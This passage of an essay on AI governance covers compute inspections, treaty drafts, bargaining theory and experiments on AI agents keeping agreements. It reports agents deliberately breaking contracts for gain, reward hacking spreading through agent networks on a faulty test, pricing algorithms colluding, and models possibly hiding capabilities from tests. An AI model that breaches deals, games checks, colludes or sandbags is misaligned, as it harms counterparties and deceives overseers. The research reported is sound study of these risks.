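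The charge identifies a real risk, and Anthropic clearly stands to gain from rules that its smaller competitors can't afford to follow. But a rule can benefit a company and still make the public safer. Congress could also exempt small developers, although VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about small models too, because users can download and modify them. Some of Amodei's requests fit the charge poorly, because a company that wanted only protection would probably ask for the opposite. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi quotes him as saying that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas and that complying with the rules should not protect a company from lawsuits.

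In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) accepts the case for slowing AI down but rejects the industry's right to manage the slowdown. He argues that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because regulation changes what companies can profit from, and observes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. His objection to industry control fits the assurance game. In that game, companies need to trust that the others will comply, and they are more likely to trust an outside authority than a competitor.

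### Washington and Beijing

President Trump rejected the September proposals within two days. He called the claim that AI would take over the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). By early December, Congress had passed no law on the subject.

The most developed bill is the bipartisan FRONTIER Act. It would make developers of the most capable models publish safety plans, report incidents and submit to outside review, and would let the commerce secretary suspend development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Unless a catastrophe was imminent, this power would leave the speed of development to the companies. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the package containing the bill would also override, for three years, state laws on how companies build models. Senator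 Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a much stricter bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Landes (2026), in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, writes that their bill would also restrict systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations until a federal review process was running, with prison sentences of up to 20 years for violations.

The November elections improved the prospects for such bills, but not enough to overcome a veto. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) count at least 259 Democratic seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, as Wiblin explains in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. Even if every Democrat voted for a bill, it would need the votes of up to 31 Republican representatives and up to 11 Republican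 senators. The public is less divided, and Wiblin cites polls in which 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly.

China also rejected a slowdown. Its foreign ministry said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). RBC-Ukraine's *Китай слідом за Трампом не підтримує сповільнення розвитку ШІ*, citing NBC News, reports that the ministry called the development of AI a general trend that nobody can stop. China's government is one of the two best placed to disprove this claim of inevitability. The ministry did support cooperation on the risks.

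Amodei's proposal gave China good reason to be suspicious. Stan (2026) points out in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei's September essay also urged the United States not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them. NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call* reports that the state-backed newspaper Global Times called the plan a "Cold War playbook" for holding back Chinese technology. The Baruch Plan for atomic energy failed for a similar reason.

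In the assurance game, both sides value slowing together at 4. If a joint slowdown would preserve an American lead, China might value it at 1, which is less than the 2 it gets when both race. No amount of trust or inspection would then persuade China to slow down, so the United States would have to offer better terms. Wiblin thinks tighter chip controls would instead strengthen the American negotiating position. They might, if they convinced China that it would lose the race, but so far China has responded by developing its own chips.

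The United States and China have agreed on one modest measure. Amodei writes that the White House has established a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. He also ranks further agreements by difficulty. The easiest would be a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Requiring tests before models are released would be harder, and a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves would be harder still. Both countries would sacrifice almost nothing by accepting the ban, so only the speed limit would seriously test whether rivals can give up an advantage.

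### What inspectors would have to check

Inspectors outside a developer's building can't tell how capable its unreleased models are, so they would have to check what the developer needs to make them, starting with chips. A handful of companies design and manufacture nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, so governments could register each chip at the factory and record where it goes. Chips already sold are harder to find. Lau and colleagues report allegations that Megaspeed, a data centre company based in Singapore, helped supply restricted American chips to China.

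Large data centres are easier to find than chips because they need land, cooling and a great deal of electricity. But inspectors can't tell from the building what its chips are doing. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to find out. Each chip would occasionally store a fingerprint of the model it was working on. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to produce a record of the training that led to each fingerprint. The inspectors could repeat small parts of that training to check that the record was genuine.

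Random sampling can work well even with few inspections. Suppose a country secretly uses 1% of its registered chips for forbidden training. If inspectors check 300 chips at random, the chance that they miss all of it is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. With about a 95% chance of getting caught, even a moderate penalty is effective. But inspectors can sample only the chips they know about, so the method depends on an accurate register.

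A limit on training also has to specify an amount. The usual measure is the total number of arithmetic operations, because it depends on how many chips a developer uses and for how long. An NVIDIA H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. Ten thousand of them would take about a month to reach the 10²⁵ operations in the Sanders bill, while 16 would take about 50 years. Inspectors could therefore ignore very small groups of chips.

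This measure has become less reliable as training methods have changed. In one common method, a model attempts the same kind of task many times and the developer reinforces the attempts that succeed. Producing those attempts uses chips in much the same way as answering customers' questions, so an inspector who saw a data centre running a finished model might be unable to tell whether the centre was serving the public or training a successor.

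Automated research is the hardest activity to limit. An AI system that looks for better training methods may need fairly little computing power, and the same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable. Amodei's 60- to 90-day wait avoids part of this difficulty because it applies to a model for a fixed period after training. Inspectors would still have to see a company's internal records to know what its researchers had asked the model to do.

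Companies may not show them those records. According to thezvi, Anthropic and OpenAI have let evaluators in but have not given them everything an employee could see, to protect trade secrets. Both companies volunteered for this and chose evaluators they trusted. A government would be much more reluctant to let a rival's inspectors examine a model with military uses.

### Treaty proposals

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published one of the most complete draft treaties, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Aaron Scher and colleagues propose a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a facility that inspectors could monitor. People could keep using existing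 models.

These limits support each other. Someone who hid 16 H100s would need about five years to reach the banned amount of training, so a cheat would have to hide a much larger installation or many small ones. The draft also restricts research into more efficient methods, which makes it stronger than a simple limit on training. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. If that continued for four years, a developer could do with 10²⁴ operations what had previously taken 64 times as many, so a treaty that limited computing power but not research would gradually stop working.

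Restricting research is also the draft's greatest weakness. Amodei compares a speed limit on AI to the Cold War treaties that capped missiles, but a new training method can be a few pages of text, which is harder for inspectors to detect than a missile. Governments would have to monitor researchers and rely on whistleblowers. The draft would also ban far more than the companies have offered to give up, since OpenAI probably used about 20 times as much training for GPT-4 in 2022 as the draft would permit. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

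A waiting period like Amodei's is easier to accept because each company would lose only months. But it is easier to evade, and it wouldn't prevent anyone from eventually building a system that nobody could control. The Altman and Brockman memo addresses that danger more directly by proposing limits on capability itself. However, measuring how far a system exceeds human intelligence is harder than counting operations, particularly if the system can recognize a test and hide what it can do.

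None of these plans fully explains how to punish a great power. The most obvious penalty for China would be to cut off its supply of advanced chips, but the United States already restricts that supply, so the threat has lost much of its force. American negotiators could instead offer chips as a reward for accepting inspections and stop deliveries if China cheated, though the chips could strengthen China if the agreement failed. China could threaten to restrict exports of rare earth metals, as it did in 2025. Each side could also resume racing, but that is an adequate penalty only if inspectors detect cheating before the cheater gains a large lead.

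### Money, ballots and a Chinese model

Developers have strong financial reasons not to slow down. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, 2026) reports a Bloomberg count of future spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, which includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. Companies that have signed such contracts will resist any rule that leaves their data centres idle. But a limit on training wouldn't necessarily leave them idle, because they can also run existing models for customers. The commitments are therefore better evidence that AI will spread through the economy than that nobody can slow the development of new models.

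Open-weight models are a greater obstacle. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone with suitable hardware can run or modify the model. The best ones are Chinese and some months behind the leading American models. A government that can inspect AI companies still can't recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. Even if an agreement on new training were perfectly enforced, people could keep using every open-weight model already released.

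American voters can obstruct parts of the AI industry. In November they passed about 33 of roughly 45 local measures to restrict data centres, by the count Landes cites. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) puts the number passed at more than 40. Landes notes that voters mainly worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. A company can often avoid a local ban by building elsewhere, so these votes are weak evidence that people will slow AI down. But they make delay more likely if enough other places pass similar measures, and they show politicians that opposing the industry can be popular.

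Moonshot, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its models, deliberately made one of them worse at hacking. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement.

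The example counts against the idea that competition forces every company to build the most capable model it can. No treaty or known agreement with a rival required Moonshot to do this. But most of its customers probably don't need a model that can break into computers, so the company may have lost little business. Because the weights are public, others can train the missing material back in. Moonshot changed the design of a product, as car makers do when they limit a car's top speed, but it didn't slow the development of AI.

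### What each side should expect next

Determinists and believers in coordinated choice can both explain the events of 2026. Determinists can point out that the companies signed letters and a voluntary accord while releasing more capable models faster than ever. Believers in coordinated choice can reply that the leaders of rival companies asked for binding limits within months of the first serious incident, and that the Montreal Protocol also took years to negotiate. The two sides differ more clearly in what they expect over the next two years.

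| What to watch | What a determinist expects | What a believer in choice expects |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's delay | It ends by the time a rival threatens to move ahead | Anthropic extends it if the safety work is unfinished, and a rival does the same |
| American law | Congress requires reports and audits but no real delay | Congress requires a wait that costs the leading companies time |
| The United States and China | They ban uses that neither country wants | They accept inspected limits on training or automated research |
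| Computing power | Companies use all they can get to build better models | Companies under an agreement use less for training than they could afford |
| Open-weight models | Developers stop removing dangerous skills when it costs them customers | Other developers copy Moonshot, even at some cost |

A limit on AI training, checked by inspectors, would be the hardest of these results for a determinist to explain, because both governments would be giving up a large military and economic advantage with no good substitute. The limit would also have to last. A country that kept to it for several years, including a period when it could have gained a lead by breaking it, would have done what Barnett and colleagues think impossible in the long run.

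Some kinds of slowdown would support neither side. If companies trained fewer models because investors lost confidence or they couldn't get enough electricity, nobody would have chosen the slowdown. A failure to reach an agreement would be ambiguous too, since one president's veto might explain it. The determinist would have a stronger case if both governments signed a treaty with workable inspections and one of them broke it anyway to get ahead.

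## Could AI systems make agreements easier to reach and keep?

The United States and China can't slow AI down just by promising to, because neither can rely on the other's word. Some people hope that AI will ease this problem by negotiating, checking and enforcing agreements better than humans can. Whether AI could help depends on why agreements fail, which political scientists have studied closely in the case of war.

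### Why rational governments fight

War destroys things that both sides value, so two governments that could foresee the result would do better to agree to it without fighting. The political scientist James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked what stops them. In his model, states A and B divide something worth 1, such as a disputed territory. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability *p*, and the fighting itself causes losses of *a* to A and *b* to B. Fighting is therefore worth *p* − *a* to A and 1 − *p* − *b* to B. Both prefer a peaceful split if it gives A more than *p* − *a* and less than *p* + *b*.

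Suppose A has a 0.6 chance of winning and the war would cost each side 0.1. War is then worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B, and any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 is better for both. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. Its width equals the combined cost of the war, so there is a deal that both sides prefer to war whenever fighting is costly.

The model assumes that governments don't enjoy gambling and can divide what they are fighting over. A throne can't be divided, but governments can usually offer money or a concession on something else. Powell (2006) argues that a bargaining range exists even when the prize is indivisible. For example, a lottery that gave A's candidate the throne with probability 0.6 would offer each side the same odds as a war, without the losses from fighting.

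Governments can still fail to agree on a deal within the range if one knows something the other doesn't. Suppose A thinks there is a 60% chance that war would cost B 0.3 and a 40% chance that it would cost B only 0.1. B will accept a demand for 0.7 in either case, but will accept a demand for 0.9 only if war would cost it 0.3. If A expects 0.5 from war, demanding 0.9 gives it 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74 on average. That is more than the 0.7 it could get for certain, so A demands 0.9 and runs a 40% risk of war.

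If B says its costs are low, A learns nothing, because B would say so whether or not it was true. Economists call such statements cheap talk, because the speaker loses nothing by making them and isn't bound by them. In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect because German leaders already expected Russia to bluster.

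Sometimes a government can't reveal the truth without losing its advantage. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had much better intelligence about both armies. It might have won concessions by sharing what it knew, but the Russians had no reason to believe an unsupported claim, and explaining the plan of attack would have helped them defeat Japan.

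Even when neither side has any secrets, a deal can fail because one of them would later gain by breaking it, which is called a commitment problem. Suppose the territory yields 1 a year for five years, and the winner of a war keeps it from then on. A's chance of winning is 0.6 this year but will rise to 0.9 next year. If B fights now, it can expect 0.4 × 5 − 0.1 = 1.9. If B waits, A can offer it at most the first year's entire yield of 1. After that, B's threat to fight is worth only 0.1 × 4 − 0.1 = 0.3, so A has no reason to give it more. B attacks because it can expect at most 1.3 from peace.

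Both would have been better off if A had paid B 0.4 a year throughout. B would have received 2 instead of 1.9, and A would have kept 3 instead of the 2.9 it could expect from war. But nothing would make A continue the payments once it was stronger.

An advantage to striking first can also rule out a deal. If A wins with probability 0.75 when it attacks first and 0.45 when B does, and each side would lose the equivalent of 0.10 of the disputed value by fighting, then A needs a share of at least 0.65 to hold back, but B will concede no more than 0.55, so no division satisfies both.

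Powell traces several kinds of commitment problem to large, rapid shifts in power. In some cases a concession causes the shift. In 1938 Britain and France let Germany take Czechoslovakia's fortified borderlands in return for peace, and within six months Germany had occupied the rest of the Czech lands. AI could make such problems worse before it solves any, because a country that expects its rival to gain a decisive lead in AI is in the same position as B.

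### Proofs, monitors and treaty bots

Assadi thinks technology might reduce each of these obstacles. Leaders could use AI assistants to predict the consequences of their choices, manage complicated negotiations and avoid decisions made in anger. He suggests that better foresight might have prevented the First World War, since the German, Russian and Austrian leaders did not realise how large a war they were starting. For this to work, the assistants would have to forecast better than the leaders' existing advisers, and the leaders would have to listen to them. Even then, the assistants would only prevent mistakes, and the governments in Fearon's model go to war without making any.

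Where private information is an obstacle to agreement, a zero-knowledge proof might overcome it by showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Ann wants to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls have different colours. He hides them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, then shows them to her again and asks whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and her chance of being right twenty times in a row would be about one in a million. After twenty correct answers, he is convinced that the balls differ but still doesn't know what colour each one is.

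Assadi gives the example that the United States would find it hard to prove it could retaliate after a nuclear attack without helping an enemy destroy that ability. A mathematical proof could in principle support the claim without revealing where American submarines are. But it would show only that the claim followed from certain data, so the other side would also need a reason to believe that the data described real submarines. A leader's willingness to fight is even harder to prove, because no file records it and lie detectors are unreliable. AI systems that decided whether to fight might be able to reveal their intentions more convincingly than people can, if anyone learned to read those intentions from the systems' internal workings.

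People can also tamper with the software that produces the evidence. In 2015 the Underhanded C Contest, an annual competition for programs that look innocent but do harm, asked for software to inspect nuclear warheads. Entrants had to make the software accept fake warheads, so that a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept. The winner secretly changed how much of the measurement the program compared, so an object with very little nuclear material counted as a warhead. A stricter programming language might have blocked this trick, but two governments could still misunderstand what their shared program did.

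Better monitoring would help with promises that one side might break later. Assadi describes the fishers of Alanya in Turkey, who agreed in the 1970s to divide their waters into numbered spots. They drew lots for their starting spots and moved along one spot each day. They enforced the system themselves, which was practical because anyone who took the wrong spot was taking it from a neighbour. AI could help monitor agreements with thousands of parties, or examine more satellite images and shipping records than people could.

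For that to work, the forbidden activity must leave traces that sensors can detect, which is doubtful for some research on AI. The monitoring system must also be hard to deceive, but the party it watches may have equally good AI for producing fakes. A country may also refuse monitoring thorough enough to convince its rival, because the monitoring would expose military secrets. Assadi thinks it is unclear whether technology will favour transparency or deception in the long run.

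The most ambitious idea is to bind the parties in advance. Jon Hovi and colleagues have proposed that countries joining an environmental treaty should deposit large sums, which they would lose if they broke it. In the five-year example, A gains 1.3 by cutting its payments after the first year, since B then gets 0.3 instead of 1.6. The deposit would have to exceed 1.3, which is more than the territory yields in a year. The holder would also have to be someone neither side could threaten. Cryptographic escrow, in which software releases the money when certain conditions are met, has so far been used mainly by criminals, but it might one day remove the need for a trusted holder.

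Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman have suggested "treaty bots", machines that rivals would build together to enforce their agreements. Others expect advanced AI systems to show one another their code to prove that they will keep a promise. This would require predicting a system's behaviour by examining it. Today's systems consist largely of billions of learned numbers, and Assadi points out that future systems of this kind might understand their own workings no better than people understand their brains. Each side would also need to know that the system it had examined was the one in charge, and that the owner could not replace it afterwards.

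Reliable commitments can also cause war. Suppose A builds a machine that will fight unless A gets 0.65, while B builds one that will fight unless B gets 0.45. Either demand alone would leave the other side better off than war, but together they add up to 1.1, more than the total available. If neither government learns of the other's machine in time, they fight even though both would have accepted a compromise.

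### Bargaining that costs almost nothing

Businesses and individuals can usually rely on courts to enforce their deals, but the trouble of making a deal often stops them. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that such transaction costs shape how firms and markets are organised. In 1960 he concluded that without these costs, people could resolve the harm they do to one another by bargaining.

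Suppose a workshop's noise costs each of 100 neighbours $20, and a quieter machine would cost $1,200. The neighbours would all gain by buying the machine for $12 each. But if reaching an agreement costs each of them $15 in time and effort, they would each spend $27 to avoid a $20 loss. If AI agents could negotiate for $1 a person, the deal would go ahead.

*The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents could make this kind of change across the economy. An agent could find trading partners, negotiate with them, verify who they are and help enforce the contract. MIT IDE's *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets* gives the example of someone using an agent instead of a broker to find and secure a flat. Horton, Shahidi and colleagues (2025) note in their slides on the paper that many transaction costs are labour costs. The effect could therefore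 be large, because AI makes labour cheap.

Copyright licensing is a plausible early use for AI agents that negotiate agreements. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (Jurcys and Fenwick, 2026) reports that rights holders and AI companies had made about 280 licensing deals by April 2026. The best-known involve large organisations such as News Corp, whose agreement with OpenAI was reportedly worth over $250 million. A photographer whose picture would earn a few cents can't pay a lawyer to negotiate a licence, but an AI agent might do it for less than the picture earns.

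Shahidi and colleagues think evidence is needed to tell whether people would gain overall, and they don't claim that everyone would benefit. If applying for a job or a flat takes no effort, employers and landlords may receive thousands of applications that mean very little. Sellers may also make their prices harder to compare.

Easier negotiation also leaves some of the hardest problems unsolved. Each neighbour of the workshop would still like to refuse and let the others pay for the machine. Firms in the AI Layoff Trap could easily promise one another to keep their workers, but each would still profit by automating. Talk works better when nobody gains by breaking the deal, as in an assurance game, where each side wants to cooperate if the other will. When someone would gain, the parties need some way to change what they earn by breaking the deal.

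### Do AI agents keep their agreements?

Researchers have begun to test this by having AI agents play games that reward selfish behaviour. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models in four social dilemmas and told each to maximise its own points. In one of these, the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, but a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 and the cooperator gets none. Five of the six models defected almost every time, while GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

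The researchers then added arrangements that can make cooperation worthwhile. In the table, 0% is what the agents would earn if everyone defected, and 100% is what they would earn if everyone cooperated.

| Arrangement | How it works | All models equally common | After less successful models lose users |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Agents play once | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, full | Agents change partners and see each partner's record, and the records of that partner's past partners | 23% | Not tested |
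| Reputation, simple | Agents change partners and see only each partner's own record | 32% | Not tested |
| Repetition | The same agents meet again and remember | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | Agents can let a third party choose for them, by a plan they know in advance | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | Agents can agree on payments that depend on what each does | 80% | 100% |

A contract might require a player who defects to give the other player 2 points. Defecting against a cooperator then yields 3 − 2 = 1 point, less than the 2 from cooperating. Repetition discourages defection because the other player can retaliate in later rounds. There was always an 80% chance of another round, so a pair played five on average. Two players who always cooperated could expect 10 points each, while one who defected at once and provoked permanent retaliation could expect 3 + 4 = 7.

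In theory, every arrangement except perhaps the simple reputation system could sustain full cooperation among these agents, so the large differences come from how the models behaved. The models used reputations especially badly, cooperating less with partners who had just cooperated with someone else than with partners who had no record.

The last column matters most for the debate about competition. Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which users switched to whichever models earned the most. This switching drove out the more cooperative models when no arrangement was in place, but brought cooperation close to its maximum under repetition, mediation or contracts. Competitive pressure can therefore favour cooperation if the rules reward it. However, the experimenters supplied those rules and carried out every payment automatically, which no one can do for two governments.

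In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) tested agents that had to write their own terms. Two players crossed a board of red and blue squares and paid a chip of the matching colour for each step. One had plenty of red chips and the other plenty of blue, so many boards required them to help each other. A player who finished got 20 points plus 5 for each chip left, and one who didn't got nothing. The players could promise to pay for each other's later steps, but on average they broke 32% of those promises. The rate ranged from 1% to 94% across models.

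The researchers then let players negotiate a contract before the first move. With the terms written as code that transferred the chips automatically, the players' combined score rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On boards where each player needed the other, both finished 79% of the time, up from 61% without a contract.

Contracts in ordinary language made things worse on those boards, and both players finished only 46% of the time. A separate AI model read the negotiation and decided which moves the contract covered. These contracts covered about as many squares as the coded ones, but neither kind usually covered enough, so players still needed to make extra trades. Players with an ordinary-language contract made fewer of them, apparently because they relied too heavily on a vague agreement.

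When one player could finish alone and the other couldn't, the coded contracts raised the weaker player's score by 68% and made no significant difference to the stronger player's. This result is encouraging for weaker parties but may not last, because a more capable agent in the stronger position might demand a share of the gain or refuse to sign. Each model also played only against a copy of itself, usually once per board, and none of the six was among the best available by 2026.

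Sajja and Zimmermann (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, used newer models and removed the enforcement. Two agents, playing a customer and a catering supplier, negotiated a contract and then carried it out over 11 simulated weeks, while prices changed and food spoiled. They reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations, but about 15% of the deals left at least one side worse off than no deal would have. In one highly uncertain setting, only three of the nine pairings of models produced contracts that benefited both sides.

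The researchers tested whether agents would keep a contract by giving them 180 prepared contracts and a partner that complied unless the agent broke the terms first. Agents broke the terms first in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate when it played the customer, typically withholding the last payment after all the food had arrived. It earned about 6% more than a customer that kept the contract. Making the contracts easier to fulfil didn't reduce breaches, and a preliminary analysis of the customers' written reasoning classed about 94% of their breaches as deliberate.

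These agents had instructions to maximise their own gain. When the researchers told them not to break a contract first, or told them they would deal with the same partner again, breaches fell to between 3% and 13% of games, though the agents usually earned less. So the agents could keep agreements when given a reason to. An owner who profits from breaches has no obvious motive to add such an instruction, but a court or a lasting business relationship would give both owner and agent a reason not to break contracts.

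### Cheats and cartels

An agreement among thousands of agents also depends on what the rest do when a few break the rules. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents wrote programs that had to pass several tests. One test was faulty and rejected correct code, so agents could pass it only by gaming it, which the instructions forbade.

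When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's work, 94% of agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted then cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Catching a cheat did not always stop others from copying it. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated.

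Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, let each agent see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheating agent in each network. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents stayed silent, cheating reached 30% after three rounds. When they posted warnings about the faulty test, it stayed at 12%.

Not every model behaved this way. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the next problem. The experiments covered only one kind of task, and the agents were teammates, not rivals who had signed a contract. Still, the experiments give a reason to doubt that an agent that keeps the rules when tested alone will keep them among many others. If a million agents run on the same few models, one visible breach could spread much faster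 than it would among people.

Any arrangement that helps agents keep a useful agreement can also help them keep a harmful one. Suppose the two players in the prisoner's dilemma are shops, and "cooperating" means charging a high price. The contract that gets them 2 points each then creates a cartel, and their customers pay more.

Simple pricing programs have already learned to coordinate without a contract. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues reported that programs competing in a simulated market kept prices above the competitive level without communicating. If one cut its price, the other did the same, and prices then gradually rose again. Stephanie Assad and colleagues later studied German petrol stations that appeared to have adopted pricing software. Profit margins rose at those with competitors nearby. Where there were only two stations, margins rose only if both had adopted the software.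 Competition law mostly targets agreements between companies, so it is hard to apply when each company has simply bought a program that learns to set prices.

Jurcys and Fenwick list collusion, conflict and miscoordination among the ways bargaining between agents could fail. They propose supervision at three levels: legal rules, technical standards for the agents, and a body that oversees the whole market. Supervisors could use AI to look for suspicious prices. Vaid's strict reviewer is modest evidence that one AI system can police others without taking their side, although it had no reward for siding with them.

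### Whose agreement is it?

Two agents may both keep a deal that the people they represent would not have chosen. In Sajja and Zimmermann's study, both agents consented to the deals that left one side worse off. In real trade, the agent's owner would bear that loss and might never have read the terms.

Having people read every contract that AI agents sign would bring back much of the work the agents are supposed to save. If a company's agents sign 1,000 contracts a day and each takes a person 20 minutes to check, the company would need about 42 people working eight-hour days. It could instead limit what agents may agree to and have people check only a random sample and any unusually large contracts. These measures would catch a single bad contract more easily than a harmful pattern, such as thousands of small concessions that together make the company dependent on one supplier.

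The same difficulty would be more serious for governments. Two states might let their AI systems negotiate a treaty with thousands of linked conditions, each adjusting automatically as circumstances changed. The treaty could be more stable than anything diplomats could write. But if no minister understood it, the officials who signed it would have only formal authority over its terms, and a later government might be afraid to change any part in case the rest collapsed. Contracts in ordinary language are easier for people to read, but in Wyse and colleagues' experiment they worked much less well than contracts written in code. A treaty might therefore need both a coded version and a readable one, with a rule about which prevails when they differ.

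Some people would have no agent in the negotiation. Fearon's bargaining range includes every deal that states A and B both prefer to war, and some of those deals may harm state C. Czechoslovakia's government had no part in the 1938 Munich talks, where other powers gave away its borderlands. Easier bargaining would help outsiders only if they had agents of their own and something the others needed, such as a legal right to block the deal. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) describes how agents deal with one another and with people as a design choice that institutions can shape. That choice includes who gets to be a party, and existing governments and companies would make it before the agents began to bargain.

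## What would let people choose the long-run future, and at what cost?

A treaty between two states binds only those states and covers only the matters they agreed on, even if machines enforce it perfectly. To choose the long-run future, people would have to keep competitive pressure from deciding it anywhere in the world, for as long as they wanted their choice to last. Assadi describes three conditions that could make this possible: a world government, strong coordination among independent parties, or a strong defensive advantage, meaning that technology makes territory and resources much easier to hold than to seize.

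### A government for the whole world

A world government could ban a practice that gives its users an advantage but that almost nobody wants to spread. For example, it could cap the number of copies of digital workers and send police into any country that ignored the cap before that country outgrew the others.

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency must be able to defeat every threat to its supremacy and to control the main features of its domain, such as taxes and the division of territory. A democratic world republic would qualify, and so would a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that nobody could resist. Even a moral code could qualify if its followers favoured one another and became so numerous that everyone else had to join. A singleton need not run daily life, and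 Bostrom imagines a machine that guarantees security in the background while people hardly notice it.

Countries might form a world government voluntarily by giving more power to international bodies. The International Atomic Energy Agency helps countries develop civilian nuclear power and withholds that help from those it believes are seeking weapons. Assadi notes that such bodies can't use force against a state that defies them, and that they would become a world government if they could. A new ideology might also unite countries that existing powers could not. Someone in the year 600 who tried to predict which state would rule the Middle East and North Africa would have considered the Persian and Byzantine empires and missed Islam, which did not yet exist.

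The other route is conquest. The industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15%, which means its output grew about 17-fold relative to the rest of the world's. The same relative growth would take a country from 15%, roughly the share of China or the United States, to about 76%. Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration could take it to 95%, but that would require more than 100-fold relative growth. Even then, a small rival with nuclear weapons might be able to hold out. But a country that learned to block nuclear missiles might conquer the others with a much smaller economic lead.

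Bostrom thinks that a singleton will probably form eventually, partly because people have organised themselves in ever larger units, from bands to nation states and international institutions. This trend is weak evidence for a singleton, because earlier units often merged to resist a rival, and a world government would have no rival outside it. To shape the long-run future, a world government would also have to last. Even a million years would be only about a thousandth of the billion or so years that the Earth may remain habitable.

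### Agreement without a ruler

In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin argued that people who share a resource will ruin it unless a state manages it or divides it into private property. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected cases in which people had kept a shared resource from ruin without either remedy. One of Assadi's examples is the fishers of Alanya, a group of about a hundred who had sometimes fought over the best spots. They began rotating through numbered spots, spaced so that one boat's nets wouldn't interfere with another's, and limited the number of licences.

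Although the fishers could easily police one another, Ostrom classed the arrangement as fragile. Some of her other cases lasted much longer. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade anyone from sending more cows to the shared summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. Neighbours could easily check whether someone had broken it.

These successes are hard to repeat among states that compete over AI. A fisher who took someone else's spot gained only a day's catch, but a country that secretly broke a limit on AI might gain enough of a lead to ignore the agreement from then on. The campaign against CFCs is a closer model because it worked worldwide, but a country that kept making CFCs could not have used them to dominate the rest.

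Technology might ease the information and commitment problems that stop rivals from agreeing. Agreement would also be easier if rivals wanted more similar things or had less to gain by fighting. Assadi cites an argument by Ben Garfinkel that prosperity could reduce the gains from fighting. Suppose each doubling of wealth is worth 1 unit to a person. Someone who has four times the minimum they need for life to be worth living would lose 2 units by dying, so they would accept up to a one-in-three chance of death if surviving meant their wealth doubled. Someone with 1,024 times that minimum would lose 10 units, so they would accept no more than a one-in-eleven chance.

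This argument works only if the people who decide share the danger and care less about each additional dollar as they get richer. Both conditions might fail if AI systems made decisions for a state. Rivals' moral and political goals could also converge, for example if better social science settled factual disputes that people had mistaken for disputes about values. But some conflicts would probably remain, because people can agree on all the facts and still want the same piece of land.

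### Safe behind a strong defence

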